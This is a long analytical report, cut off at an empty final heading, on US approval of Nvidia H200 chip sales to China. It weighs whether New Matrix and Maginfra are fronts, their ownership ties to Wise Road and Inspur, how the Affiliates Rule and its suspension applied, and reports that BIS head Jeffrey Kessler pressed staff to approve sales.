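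The company may not have started operating because Beijing has held back imports of the H200, leaving it with nothing to assemble. Brookings, a Washington think tank, says Chinese companies had not bought any H200s by mid-May 2026 because of Beijing's objections. In early November, according to the Reuters report that 彭 cites, about 600,000 of the chips were still in Hong Kong awaiting import approval. A small firm in that position would save money by not hiring technicians or renting a workshop.

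Maginfra's furnished but apparently unused room is roughly what one would expect from such a firm. The explanation is less convincing for New Matrix, which had not installed lights 17 months after its creation. Someone also had to find a customer for the servers and supply information for the licence application, but a few people could do that from an investor's office and leave no trace at the industrial park.

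A company waiting for its first chips could also meet the definition of a shell without intending to deceive. But BIS would then have been judging a business plan with no factory or past work to check it against, so who was behind the plan would matter more.

**The company may have moved.** A firm can normally move within China without telling BIS. It must register the new address with the Chinese authorities, usually within 30 days, but reporters who relied on an older record could still have gone to the wrong place.

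The condition of New Matrix's unit doesn't rule out a move. Landlords in China often hand over commercial space as bare concrete for the tenant to fit out, and some leases require a departing tenant to strip it again. But the property managers should have a record of any former tenant, or of one that had signed a lease and was about to move in. They had no record of New Matrix, so a move is the least likely of the three explanations, unless the company rented from someone else in the building. There is too little detail about Maginfra to judge.

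### Evidence that would tell these explanations apart

Staff insurance records are the easiest place to start. Between January and June, Chinese companies file an annual report for the previous year that includes the number of employees enrolled in social insurance, which anyone can look up online. A company created in June 2025 had to file its first report by 30 June 2026. If New Matrix reported 50 insured employees, it would almost certainly have a workplace somewhere. Zero would be harder to interpret, because the report covers 2025, before the company could have assembled any H200s under the new policy, and because staff may be on the payroll of an affiliate or an employment agency. The report for 2026, due by mid-2027, should be more informative.

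The same public register shows whether the authorities have listed a company for "abnormal operations". They can list a company if they can't reach it at its registered address. One way to establish this is to send two letters at least 15 days apart. If nobody signs for either, the company counts as unreachable. Such a listing would confirm that Chinese officials had also failed to reach New Matrix, and that its absence wasn't limited to the day a reporter came. The lack of a listing would prove little, since officials may never have checked.

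A lease would show whether New Matrix ever had the right to use the unit, from what date, and who was paying the rent. Who paid could be the most useful detail, because a parent company or an investor sometimes pays the rent of a firm that has no income. Leases are private, but the unit's owner would have a copy if one exists. BIS could also ask for a lease while considering an application, or require one as a condition of a licence.

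Tax filings could help show whether a company is dormant or operates somewhere other than its registered address. An assembler building servers with other chips while it waited for H200s would have purchases of parts and sales of machines in its value-added tax records. Company tax returns are confidential in China, so reporters would be unlikely to see them. However, the company could give them to the exporter supplying it, which would have good reason to ask if it had noticed the red flags.

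The strongest evidence would be a working assembly plant. A server with eight H200s weighs more than 100 kilograms and can draw about 10 kilowatts. Assemblers normally run finished machines under load before delivery, so testing 50 at once would take around 500 kilowatts, plus cooling. Such a plant needs a large electricity connection, a loading area and trained technicians, and is hard to hide from a visitor who knows where it is. If New Matrix planned to hire a contract manufacturer, the plant would belong to another company, and the confidential licence application should give that company's name and address.

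Analysts link Maginfra to Inspur, a large server maker with its own factories. If Inspur were to do the assembly, that would explain Maginfra's unused office, but it would also put the licence at much greater risk, because Inspur is on the Entity List.

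## What company records show about the owners

Chinese company records list New Matrix's owners, and a search for their names leads to companies connected to Wise Road, a private equity firm that the Commerce Department put on the Entity List in 2024. The New York Times also reported ties between three other approved firms (Maginfra, Zhejiang Yindun Cloud Technology and Shanghai Jiatang) and companies that supply the Chinese military or are under US restrictions. Accounts of its investigation give no shareholding percentages for any of the four firms. The missing percentages matter because when US law extends Entity List restrictions to an unlisted company, it does so based on percentage of ownership. A shared director or patent can give officials good reason to examine an application more closely, but it has no automatic legal effect.

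### What the Chinese registers contain

Every mainland company has an entry in a free government database, which also carries annual staff figures and "abnormal operations" notices. The entry lists the company's registered capital, directors, legal representative (the person whose signature binds it) and, for most private companies, shareholders. Commercial services such as Qichacha and Tianyancha copy the data and let users find every other company where a person's name appears.

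The register doesn't publish identity numbers, so a link between two entries may be based only on a matching name. Li Bin, the founder of Wise Road, has the same name in Latin letters as the founder of the electric carmaker Nio. Their names are written with different Chinese characters, but many people share the same characters too. A match is more convincing if several names recur together, or if the two companies also share a phone number or an address.

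The shareholder named in the register may be holding the shares for someone else. Chinese courts generally uphold such nominee agreements between the two parties, and nobody has to publish them.

A search for large shareholdings could also miss a private equity firm's control of a company. A firm like Wise Road normally invests through limited partnerships, in which outside investors supply nearly all the money and the manager makes the decisions. If a fund raises 1 billion yuan and its manager contributes 10 million, the manager has 1% of the capital but close to full control of the fund.

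The Chinese government probably knows more about New Matrix's owners than the public register shows. Since November 2024, most new companies have had to report their beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control them, to a database open to Chinese authorities and banks but not to the public. New Matrix was set up after that, so it probably had to file. US officials can't search the database, but they could have asked for a copy of the filing when considering the licence.

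### New Matrix, Wise Road and Li Bin

Times of AI gives the most precise account of the New Matrix link, reporting that two of the company's primary owners appear in the records of companies connected to Wise Road and to Li Bin. This could describe very different relationships. An owner could be a shareholder or director of a Wise Road company, or could once have invested in the same start-up as Wise Road. The published accounts don't identify the two owners or say whether they are people or companies.

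In each case, the link is through New Matrix's owners and their other business. Neither Wise Road nor Li Bin is reported to hold shares in New Matrix, and the newspaper would probably have featured such a holding prominently if it had found one. An owner who sits on the board of a Wise Road company still owns the New Matrix shares personally, and US law doesn't attribute them to Wise Road.

HardverFokusz.hu calls Li Bin the founder of New Matrix, almost certainly by mistake, since in the fuller accounts he founded Wise Road. Tom's Hardware writes that the approved firms' *executives* often have links to sanctioned companies, while The Business Times and Times of AI refer to New Matrix's *owners*. Both could be true, since the owners of a small company often run it, but the law treats owners and executives differently.

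Li Bin also chairs Tsinghua Unigroup, according to AiSeek. Unigroup is a chip and computing conglomerate that grew out of Tsinghua University in Beijing. It defaulted on its bonds in 2020 and then went through a court-supervised restructuring. A consortium led by Wise Road and another investment firm, JAC Capital, took it over in July 2022, and Li became chairman. Wise Road's tie to Unigroup is much firmer than its tie to New Matrix because it involves both investment and a shared leader.

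### Why the United States listed Wise Road and New H3C Semiconductor

The Commerce Department added Wise Road and JAC Capital to the Entity List in December 2024, saying that Wise Road had helped the Chinese government acquire companies with strategically sensitive chip technology. Wise Road's best-known attempt at such a deal was its $1.4 billion bid for Magnachip, a South Korean chipmaker listed in the US. The bid collapsed in 2021 after American officials objected on national security grounds.

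These grounds concern buying foreign chip companies, not smuggling AI chips or running computers for the Chinese armed forces, so they are little evidence of what a company associated with Wise Road would do with H200s. They do suggest that the Commerce Department regards Wise Road as working for the Chinese state, which may affect how far the department would trust such a company's promises about end users.

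The connection to the military accusation is less direct. In November 2021 the Commerce Department listed New H3C Semiconductor Technologies, a Unigroup subsidiary that designs chips for networking equipment, for supporting the modernisation of the Chinese military. Li Bin became Unigroup's chairman in 2022, after the conduct that led to the listing.

New Matrix is connected to New H3C Semiconductor through two of New Matrix's owners, then companies connected to Wise Road, then Li Bin, then Unigroup and its subsidiaries. Some of these links are shareholdings, and others are people the companies have in common. "Ties to a military supplier" fairly describes Unigroup but is a stretch for New Matrix on this evidence.

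### Whether New Matrix is a front

The two analysts who suspect that New Matrix is a front think it may act for firms associated with Wise Road. 彭 stresses that this is their conjecture and that no government has confirmed it. Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, has called both New Matrix and Maginfra possible fronts for chip smuggling, according to *Trump administration cleared 580,000 Nvidia AI chips for China* (Mark, 2026), a short post on a finance blog. His remark is politically important because of his position, but it is not a ruling.

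The company records offer some support for the idea that New Matrix acts for someone else. Two owners with the same outside connection are less likely to be a coincidence than one, and New Matrix has little visible business that would explain why they invested. The analysts may also have found stronger evidence in other Chinese-language material they examined, but the accounts of their work don't describe that material.

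The overlap could have other explanations. People leave investment firms and start companies with former colleagues, and specialist investors in the Chinese chip industry back the same companies. Wise Road has invested in many semiconductor companies, so many people in the industry must appear in records connected to it.

A front also has to hide the other party, and it is harder to judge whether this company did. If a search of public records links the owners to people connected to Wise Road, nobody hid the connection well. That could mean there was nothing to hide, or that whoever set up the company didn't expect anyone to search.

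The dates don't settle whether New Matrix was set up to replace Wise Road. It was founded about six months after Wise Road was listed, which fits the idea that it replaced a firm that could no longer buy American goods. But it was also founded before Trump's decision on the H200, so if its founders wanted a front, they may have wanted it for something other than the H200.

It is also unclear who would need this front. Wise Road is an investor and has no obvious use for thousands of AI chips. Unigroup's server business, New H3C, does, as it is one of China's largest server makers and has sold machines with Nvidia chips. But the 2021 listing names only the semiconductor subsidiary, so New H3C could have sought approval under its own name, though officials might well have refused. No public report identifies New H3C as a customer of New Matrix.

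Evidence about money and orders would be more useful than another overlapping name. A bank record showing that a Wise Road fund paid New Matrix's costs, or a contract under which a Unigroup company would take the finished servers, would strongly support the analysts' view. A contract with an unrelated data-centre operator would be strong evidence against it.

### Maginfra and Inspur

HardverFokusz.hu links Maginfra to Inspur through shared patents and staff, and 彭 reports that analysts think Maginfra may be an offshoot of Inspur. The link doesn't rest on any reported shareholding, so the conclusion about who is behind Maginfra is a judgement.

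How much the patents prove depends on how they connect the two companies. If Inspur transferred patents to Maginfra, Inspur's managers chose to equip another company, and they probably wouldn't do that for a competitor without being paid or keeping some influence. If the two companies applied for patents jointly, they were at least working together. The evidence is weakest if the same engineers appear as inventors on Inspur's older patents and Maginfra's newer ones, since engineers change jobs.

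Under Chinese patent law, two companies can end up jointly owning a patent without having worked together. If someone leaves a job and within a year makes an invention related to it, the invention normally belongs to the old employer. A start-up staffed largely by engineers who recently left Inspur might have to share its first patents with Inspur for that reason alone.

The summaries also don't make clear whether the staff linking the two companies work for both at once or are former Inspur employees. Shared staff would suggest that the companies are parts of one business, while former employees would suggest only that Maginfra recruits from the country's largest server maker.

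Inspur's history is a reason to take the analysts seriously. The Commerce Department listed Inspur Group in March 2023 for acquiring American goods to support China's military modernisation. Asia Times says "subtle corporate moves" preserved the group's access to Nvidia chips afterwards. In August 2023 an Inspur company's interim report used a new name, Aivres, for its wholly owned American unit, and the next annual report omitted the unit. In March 2025 the Commerce Department listed six more Inspur subsidiaries, but not Aivres. By November 2025 the Wall Street Journal put Inspur's stake in Aivres at 33%.

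A group that has loosened its formal tie to one server company could plausibly set up another with no formal tie. That makes the offshoot theory more credible, but it isn't evidence about Maginfra itself.

The Chinese server maker Nettrix is a closer precedent. The United States listed the supercomputer manufacturer Sugon in 2019, and the New York Times reported in 2024 that former Sugon executives had founded Nettrix about six months after that listing and later sold servers with Nvidia chips. Nettrix could buy American technology freely until March 2025, when the Commerce Department added it to the Entity List by name, in the same rule that added the six Inspur subsidiaries. Shared executives can therefore lead to a new listing, but they don't extend an existing one. If officials thought Maginfra was related to Inspur as Nettrix was to Sugon, they could have listed it or refused the licence.

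### Zhejiang Yindun and Shanghai Jiatang

Times of AI says Yindun and Jiatang have "ownership ties" to Chinese military suppliers, which is a different kind of claim from the other two. Someone apparently found shareholdings, but the summaries don't include the suppliers' names or the size of the stakes, or make clear who owns whom.

The significance of an ownership link between Yindun and a military supplier depends on who owns whom. If the supplier owns most of Yindun, it can probably decide what Yindun does with its chips. If Yindun owns a small stake in the supplier, it has a financial interest in defence work, but the supplier does not control it. The two could also share a shareholder, such as a provincial investment fund with holdings in hundreds of companies. Large Chinese state investors own stakes in so many businesses that a search for a common shareholder will often find one.

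"Military supplier" isn't a legal category in US export law either. The supplier could be on the Commerce Department's Entity List or its Military End-User List. It could instead be on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, which mainly restricts the Pentagon's own purchasing and creates no export licence requirement. Mark reports that the Pentagon had flagged two of the firms that obtained permission to buy H200s, so being on its list evidently didn't rule out approval. Many companies that sell to the Chinese armed forces are on no American list.

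Yindun or Jiatang could count as a military end user because of its own work, regardless of who owns it, but the reports describe only the companies' owners.

### How US law treats companies with ties to listed ones

For most of the Entity List's history, a listing covered only the organisation it named. The Commerce Department treated subsidiaries, parents and sister companies as legally separate, though it advised exporters to be careful with them, so it had to list six Inspur subsidiaries individually two years after listing their parent. A listed company could avoid the restrictions by buying through a new subsidiary, as long as the goods didn't go on to the parent.

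The Affiliates Rule, which took effect on 29 September 2025, replaced this with a test of ownership. If listed companies own 50% or more of a foreign company, directly or indirectly, their restrictions also apply to it, even if it isn't listed itself. The rule covers owners on the Entity List and the Military End-User List, along with some people and companies under Treasury Department sanctions. It doesn't cover owners that are only on the Pentagon's list.

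BIS adds together the shares of all listed owners, including owners on different lists. The owners don't have to be related or act together. If their restrictions differ, the strictest apply.

For indirect ownership, BIS followed an approach that the Treasury has long used for sanctions. Suppose a listed company owns 50% of a holding company, which owns 50% of a server assembler. The holding company is restricted because the listed company owns 50% of it. The assembler is then restricted because the holding company owns 50% of it, even though multiplying the two stakes gives the listed company only a 25% interest.

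If the listed company instead owns 49% of the holding company, which owns all of the assembler, its economic interest in the assembler is 49%. That is almost twice as large as in the previous example. But its stake in the holding company is below the threshold, so none of the holding company's shares in the assembler count, and the rule doesn't cover the assembler.

Control isn't part of the calculation, so a listed company that owns 20% of a firm doesn't trigger the rule even if it chooses every director. BIS does treat a significant minority stake or overlapping directors as a red flag that calls for more inquiry. Leaving out control creates a gap for private equity, since a fund manager can control a company while owning very little of it.

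The rule also applies only to companies that are purchasers, consignees or end users in a sale. According to Mark, licence applications named Maginfra and New Matrix among the firms that could install the chips in Chinese data centres. A contractor that fits chips into machines at someone else's site might have none of those roles, while an assembler that takes delivery of them at its own workshop would almost certainly have one.

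### The suspension

The Affiliates Rule was in force for about six weeks. After Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in South Korea on 30 October 2025, the two governments agreed to pause several trade measures. China suspended the rare earth export controls it had announced earlier that month, and the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule for one year from 10 November.

Coverage of Chinese chip purchases sometimes omits the suspension of the 50% rule. The September 2026 Asia Times chronology of Inspur's corporate moves, for example, includes the rule's launch but not its suspension, so a reader could think the threshold was in force all along.

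All four approvals fell within that year, when BIS had returned to its older approach of treating even a wholly owned subsidiary of a listed company as legally separate from its parent.

Under the suspension order, the Affiliates Rule was to return automatically on 10 November 2026, three days after the New York Times published its article on New Matrix, unless BIS issued a new rule to prevent it. The rule's status since that date is unconfirmed. Most coverage of New Matrix and Maginfra appeared between 7 and 9 November, before the rule was due to return.

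If the rule has returned, exporters must again look into known stakes held by listed companies. That duty might not apply to New Matrix, because the reported link concerns its owners' other companies and not a shareholding by Wise Road. If BIS has extended the suspension, majority-owned affiliates remain outside the automatic restrictions.

### An example with three companies

Suppose three Chinese server assemblers each want H200s, and none is on the Entity List.

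- Company A has two listed shareholders, one with 30% and the other with 25%. Unlisted investors own the remaining 45%.
- Company B has one listed shareholder, with 33%, the same stake that Inspur reportedly held in Aivres.
- Company C has no listed shareholder, but its chief executive and one of its directors hold similar posts at a listed company.

| Company | Ownership that counts | Affiliates Rule in force | Affiliates Rule suspended |
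|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% + 25% = 55% | Entity List restrictions apply | No automatic restrictions, but the stakes are a red flag |
| B | 33% | No automatic restrictions, but the stake is a red flag | The same |
| C | 0% | No automatic restrictions, but the shared managers are a red flag | The same |

The suspension changes the result only for Company A. Its two listed shareholders together pass the threshold, though neither has a majority and they might be rivals. If the second sold a stake of just over 5% to an unlisted investor, their combined stake would fall below 50% and the automatic restrictions would no longer apply. Company B would become subject to the rule if another listed company bought 17% of it. Company C's total listed ownership would be zero even if it shared its entire management with a listed company.

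With the Affiliates Rule in force, Company A's supplier would now need a licence for most products. An H200 already needs one, so the rule would instead change how BIS judged the application. The applicant probably couldn't certify that no Entity List party was involved, and BIS would return to a presumption of denial.

A presumption of denial is the closest the rules come to barring a sale, unless a president or commerce secretary decides to refuse every application. Officials can still grant licences, and Intel and Qualcomm sold chips under licence to the Chinese telecoms company Huawei for several years after the United States listed it in 2019.

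### Which links could have stopped an approval

None of the reported links barred BIS from approving these firms. During the suspension, an ownership tie to a listed company couldn't trigger the automatic restrictions, whatever the percentage. Case-by-case review also doesn't require a list of shareholders in its certifications, which the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) groups into technical, business, end-user and US-market requirements.

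| Firm | Reported link | What it rests on | Effect if the Affiliates Rule had been in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Matrix | Two main owners appear in records of companies connected to Wise Road | Owners' other business ties | None, unless listed companies also hold 50% or more |
| Maginfra | Patents and staff in common with Inspur | Shared people and technology, and analysts' judgement | None, unless listed companies also hold 50% or more |
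| Yindun and Jiatang | Ownership ties to military suppliers | Shareholding of unknown size and direction | Restrictions apply if the suppliers are on a relevant list and own 50% or more |

Yindun and Jiatang are the most likely of the four to have been affected by the suspension, because theirs is the only reported link that involves shares. The suspension probably made no difference to New Matrix and Maginfra. Restoring the rule wouldn't deal with companies like them, and BIS would still have to judge each applicant itself.

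All four links were reasons for closer review. When a young assembler's main owners have a history with a listed investment firm, officials should at least request its full ownership and its customers' names. The files might show that they did and received good answers. Mark reports that every application rated the risk of diversion as "low". If that includes the applications naming New Matrix and Maginfra, the people who wrote the ratings either didn't know about these ties or didn't think they mattered.

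If the analysts are right that New Matrix is a front, the ownership percentages matter much less. A listed company that is the real buyer or end user is a party to the sale even if it owns no shares in the assembler, and the suspension of the Affiliates Rule never protected it. If the application concealed that company's role, the licence would be void.

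## What current and former officials say about the approvals

A BIS official who searched for New Matrix's owners could have found the connection to Wise Road, but company records can't show whether anyone searched. Some people with knowledge of the process have talked to reporters, but none has described how BIS handled New Matrix or Maginfra.

### The report on Kessler

On 19 November 2026 The Information reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, had in recent months pressed his staff to approve H200 sales to China faster. Its sources were three people with knowledge of the matter, two of whom also said that Kessler had in some cases told staff to approve exports over other departments' objections (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*).

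The claim about objections is much more serious than the claim about speed, because telling staff to approve a sale despite an objection decides the outcome. BIS works to legal deadlines, and a manager can prioritize one product without skipping any checks.

Stanciuc's account includes no reply from Kessler or the Commerce Department. BIS did comment on its licensing that day, because the House Foreign Affairs Committee had just released licence records covering December 2025 to May 2026. A BIS spokesperson told CNBC that decisions involve "consultation among multiple U.S. Government agencies", according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). This statement is consistent with what the two sources said, since BIS can consult a department and then overrule it.

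It is not entirely clear which licences the sources meant. "Recent months" in a November article suggests summer and autumn, but the released records stop on 11 May. Kessler may have applied the pressure to later applications, or the phrase may cover the whole year.

### Where BIS can overrule an objection

If the Defense Department formally recommends denial, Commerce can lawfully overrule it only once the case reaches the Operating Committee. The committee's chair formally makes the decision but works for Commerce, so an instruction from Kessler would carry weight.

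An approval over objections is lawful if the chair considered the departments' recommendations and the objecting department had five days to appeal. It would break the rules if BIS skipped the committee or issued the licence before the five days ended. It is unclear whether an approval would be lawful if the chair already had orders to approve, since the chair would then have considered the recommendations in name only.

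The objections may not have been formal either. If a Defense official complains about a Chinese company on a call but the department files nothing before the deadline, BIS treats Defense as having no objection. The official could then honestly tell a reporter that BIS ignored Defense, even though the file would show no dispute.

A formal objection leaves a written record of the department's reasons. The chair's decision and any later vote should also be on file. If Kessler gave an instruction in person or by phone, there might be no record of it. The files could therefore prove that BIS approved a sale over an objection without proving that Kessler ordered the approval.

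No public report describes an appeal over an H200 licence. This is only weak evidence that the departments were content, because an appeal would have required a senior political appointee to oppose sales that the President had personally announced.

### Whether the pressure involved New Matrix or Maginfra

No source connects Kessler's reported pressure to either firm. Stanciuc names no Chinese company at all.

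The closest thing to a connection is an interview that House investigators held with Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026) gives this account of it:

- Around early 2026, Kessler sent Teter draft national security conditions for H200 sales to China.
- Teter passed them to Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance and perhaps Tencent and Baidu, which suggested edits.
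- He combined their positions and, at Kessler's request, presented them on a call with several US government departments.
- Chinese companies asked Nvidia to use Maginfra and New Matrix as "facilitators" for H200 sales.

The summary mentions Kessler only in the part about the conditions. It doesn't say that he knew of the request to use the two firms, or which companies made the request. The summary is a press release from the committee's Republican majority, and it quotes very little of what Teter said on these points.

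Officials can reasonably ask an exporter whether draft conditions are workable, and the exporter may need to ask its customers. Inviting the exporter's lawyer to argue those customers' case to the reviewing departments is harder to reconcile with an independent review. But the call supports BIS's statement that other departments took part, and the people on it could say what they objected to.

If Teter is right that established customers asked for the two firms, New Matrix was probably not an unknown company ordering chips on its own initiative. A customer might have wanted an assembler whose managers it already knew, or an intermediary that would attract less attention than its usual supplier. Either way, Nvidia would have known which customer to ask about New Matrix's staff and premises.

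Official sources do not confirm that BIS approved either firm. House Foreign Affairs Committee chairman Brian Mast called both "fake companies" but said only that it would be of tremendous concern "if BIS approved the sale" to them. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) likewise refers to *requests* by Nvidia to use possible smuggling fronts. The reports of approval come from Reuters and The New York Times. BIS may have approved the firms after 11 May, which would fit with Reuters first naming Maginfra in July.

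### What former officials criticise

Liza Tobin, a former China director at the White House National Security Council, told The New York Times that she had "a ton of concerns" about both Commerce and Nvidia. According to Tom's Hardware, she doubts that either checks carefully enough whether companies follow their licence terms.

Her criticism is mainly about whether anyone checks who ends up with the chips after BIS grants a licence. Tom's Hardware uses the quotation to support a different worry, that Commerce is "rubber-stamping" applications. The two are related, but BIS could vet a company thoroughly and then fail to monitor it, or the reverse.

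Tobin was also expressing a concern rather than reporting something she had seen. Nothing in the coverage suggests she had access to the licence files. Her experience makes her a good judge of what a careful review would involve, but she can't confirm that this one fell short.

Chris McGuire, another former US official, based his criticism on the released records. He told reporters it was "astonishing" that companies the Pentagon calls Chinese military companies had received over 30% of the chips, and questioned whether Commerce had done "any serious national security review".

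McGuire's 30% figure is correct for approved chips, though the records don't show how many the companies received. Tencent and its subsidiaries had approval for 150,000 chips, Alibaba for 75,000, Baidu for 43,000 and BYD for 4,000, a total of 272,000 out of 879,868, or 31%. But the figure overstates how much BIS knew about the Pentagon's view when it decided, because some recipients joined the Pentagon's list only after BIS had cleared their licences, according to Bloomberg Law. BIS did know the Pentagon's view of at least one large recipient, since Tencent, which accounts for 17% of all approved chips, had been on the list since January 2025.

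### How officials defend the reviews

In his public defence in January, Kessler said that export controls "should evolve with changes in technology, while protecting national security", as quoted in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). In November the Commerce Department pointed to the January rule, which it said "imposes significant additional national security-related requirements" on applicants, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026), an automated news report. ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said older Nvidia chips need no further restrictions.

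All of these statements defend the policy. None explains what officials did to check a particular firm.

The best evidence of restraint is that BIS approved about a quarter of the 3,444,160 chips companies asked to sell. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, told CNBC that this didn't look like an agency approving everything "willy nilly".

But Rasgon's ratio measures chips, not companies. On 19 December 2025 Nvidia applied to send 445,000 H200s to Tencent, and by May BIS had approved 75,000 Nvidia chips for it, about a sixth. If BIS had cut every request to a sixth but refused no one, the ratio would look even stricter. Seven of the nine recipients that EconoTimes lists had approval for exactly 75,000 chips, which suggests that much of the reduction came from a standard ceiling. The number of companies BIS turned down, and its reasons, would be a better test of the vetting.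 BIS says it gave Congress information on denials as well as approvals.

The dates are some evidence against the charge that the approvals were rushed. If the Tencent approval came from the December application, it could have taken up to 143 days, well beyond the nominal 90-day limit. Nvidia's spokesperson John Rizzo said that review and licensing took "more than half a year". The approvals in the May records came only five months after Trump's announcement, so he may have been including earlier preparation or later licences.

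### Staffing and workload at BIS

BIS was already struggling when the H200 applications arrived. In August 2025 Reuters reported that turmoil at the bureau had stalled thousands of licence applications, and one US official called the backlog the longest in more than three decades. The report also described resignations among senior career staff and unfilled posts.

Critics complained in 2025 that BIS was too slow, and in 2026 that it moved too quickly on one product. Both complaints can be true, because an agency with a long queue and fewer experienced people can speed up one set of applications only by delaying others or spending less time on each.

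Jon Finer, a deputy national security adviser under President Biden, predicted such a strain in January. He said the H200 rule would add considerably to the Commerce Department's workload and would rely on Chinese buyers, according to BusinessWorld's *Trump’s greenlight for Nvidia AI chips to China draws fire from lawmakers*. Mast was more positive at the time and called the rule's "know your customer" provisions "significant".

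BIS expected about 100 more applications a year, compared with the roughly 38,000 it handled in the 2023 fiscal year, and the chips approved by May came from 21 applications. But each of these applications takes far longer than an ordinary one because it involves nine certifications and several foreign parties, and a careful officer would have to search Chinese company records for each party.

Overload still doesn't explain a missed link very well. These applications were among the most closely watched at the bureau, and its head was personally involved in the conditions. If officers lacked time to look into New Matrix, it was because someone had decided not to give them that time. There is no public count of how many officers worked on H200 cases or how many of them read Chinese, and both numbers are important for judging this explanation.

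### How reliable the anonymous accounts are

"People with knowledge of the matter" could mean the licensing officer who received Kessler's instruction, a Defense official whose objection was overruled, or someone at a chip company who heard about it later. The two people who described the overruled objections are also among the three who described the pressure, so the report relies on three people in total. If they all heard about it from the same colleague, their agreement adds little evidence.

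The officials may have had reasons to talk. A week earlier, *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) reported from unnamed sources that Trump had approved curbs on chip sales three times while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Kessler's superior, stalled them. Officials who wanted the curbs would benefit from a story that made BIS look reckless. The split was also public. In November, BIS issued a rule on Chinese companies renting Nvidia chips abroad and said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it.

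Supporters of the sales also have interests. Teter spoke with government officials, including Lutnick, several times a day, according to sources in CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales*. That makes it more plausible that someone was pressuring Kessler, but it isn't evidence of what he told his staff.

Officers who thought Kessler was forcing bad approvals on them would be the most resentful witnesses but also the best placed, so a motive to leak doesn't make their claims false. On balance, the claim that Kessler pressed for speed is quite credible, because three people described it and it fits with his public support for the sales and his dealings with Teter. The claim that objections were overruled is plausible but less certain, mainly because it isn't clear what the two sources counted as an objection.

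The case files could settle much of this, since they should show when BIS registered each application, when the other departments replied, what they recommended and who made the decision. A licence issued a day or two after a written recommendation to deny would be damaging. A file with no objections would suggest that the disputes were informal or concerned other companies. Testimony from the Operating Committee's chair would be more useful than the files, since the chair would know whether an order came from more senior officials.

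### Three explanations for the approvals

If BIS did approve New Matrix and Maginfra despite their reported links to Wise Road and Inspur, officials may have missed the links, seen and accepted them, or followed rules that did not require them to check for such links.

**Officials missed the links.** The committee says that every application from Nvidia and AMD listed the risk of diversion as "low". The wording suggests that the companies supplied these ratings themselves. An officer who relied on the rating and didn't search Chinese records could easily have missed Wise Road. The Inspur link would have been harder to miss. According to J News Network, the committee's summary names Aivres, Maginfra and New Matrix as firms on multiple Nvidia applications. Inspur reportedly held a third of Aivres, an American server company, so an officer who recognised Aivres had a reason to think about Inspur.

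BIS could no longer claim ignorance once The New York Times had published its findings on both firms, by 7 November at the latest. No public report says that BIS then suspended either firm's licence.

Officials may have seen the links and accepted them. BIS approved Tencent despite its formal Pentagon designation, so a company's looser tie to a designated investor might not have worried the agency. Officials may have thought that strict conditions and limited volumes reduced the danger enough. But Tencent has large, well-known data centres that an inspector could visit, so its approval doesn't imply that officials would accept a company with no visible premises.

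When investigators asked Teter about reports that the two firms might be smuggling fronts, he questioned whether preventing diversion *within* China mattered, according to the committee's summary. If Nvidia took that view when it applied, "low" risk may have meant a low risk of the chips leaving China. BIS could not properly have read it that way, because its rule also forbids military users inside China.

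The two sources on overruled objections describe how officials could knowingly accept a risk, but there is no sign that any department objected to New Matrix or Maginfra.

The certifications don't require an assembler's list of shareholders, and the Affiliates Rule was suspended, so Nvidia could have completed every form correctly without mentioning Wise Road. The released records contain a hint that BIS paid little attention to ownership in general. Tencent had approval for 75,000 Nvidia chips, and its wholly owned subsidiary Oriental Power Holdings had approval for another 75,000 from AMD. ByteDance had the same arrangement through a subsidiary. BIS may have intended a separate allowance for each supplier, but it evidently didn't limit each corporate group to 75,000 chips.

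This explanation has the firmest support because the rule is public. It explains why the exporter didn't volunteer the owners' names, but not why officials didn't look for them, since BIS still had to judge each party's reliability.

| Explanation | What the file on New Matrix would contain | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Officials missed the links | No mention of Wise Road, even though someone ran a background check | The applications had unusually senior attention |
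| Officials accepted the links | A note or objection about Wise Road, followed by an approval | No source reports such an objection |
| The rules did not ask | Complete certifications, and no background check on the owners | BIS had a general duty to assess reliability |

The explanations can also overlap. The rules may not have required information about owners, and officers under pressure to work quickly may then have had little reason to ask for it. This could have happened without anyone knowing about Wise Road, and it fits the published rules and the better-supported part of The Information's report. It may apply to New Matrix but not to Maginfra, whose possible connection to Inspur was easier to spot.

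## What shipment and purchase records show

Hardly any licensed sales went through for most of 2026. Chinese companies had received roughly 20,000 licensed H200s by August and perhaps 30,000 to 50,000 by early November, a small fraction of what Washington had approved. No public record shows any of these chips reaching New Matrix or Maginfra. Other records describe Nvidia hardware that served Chinese users without going through an approved Chinese firm, some of it in much larger quantities.

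### The months without deliveries

Chinese companies had reportedly ordered about two million Nvidia H200 chips by January 2026. Chinese customs blocked the chips that month. Two weeks later, Beijing conditionally cleared ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to import a combined total of more than 400,000, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia’s H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China*. As of May, Nvidia had still delivered none. On 14 July, Under Secretary Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that "very few" H200s had reached China or Hong Kong.

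By then the main obstacle was the Chinese government. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* explains that every purchase needs separate approval from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in May that the Chinese government was holding back purchases to keep investment in its own chip industry.

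Beijing relaxed this policy slightly in the summer. In July, The Information reported that officials had told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s to train AI models. For inference (running finished models for users), Beijing wanted them to use Chinese processors first. Approvals could total fewer than 200,000 chips, according to the summary in *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters article published by AsiaOne.

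### The first 20,000 chips

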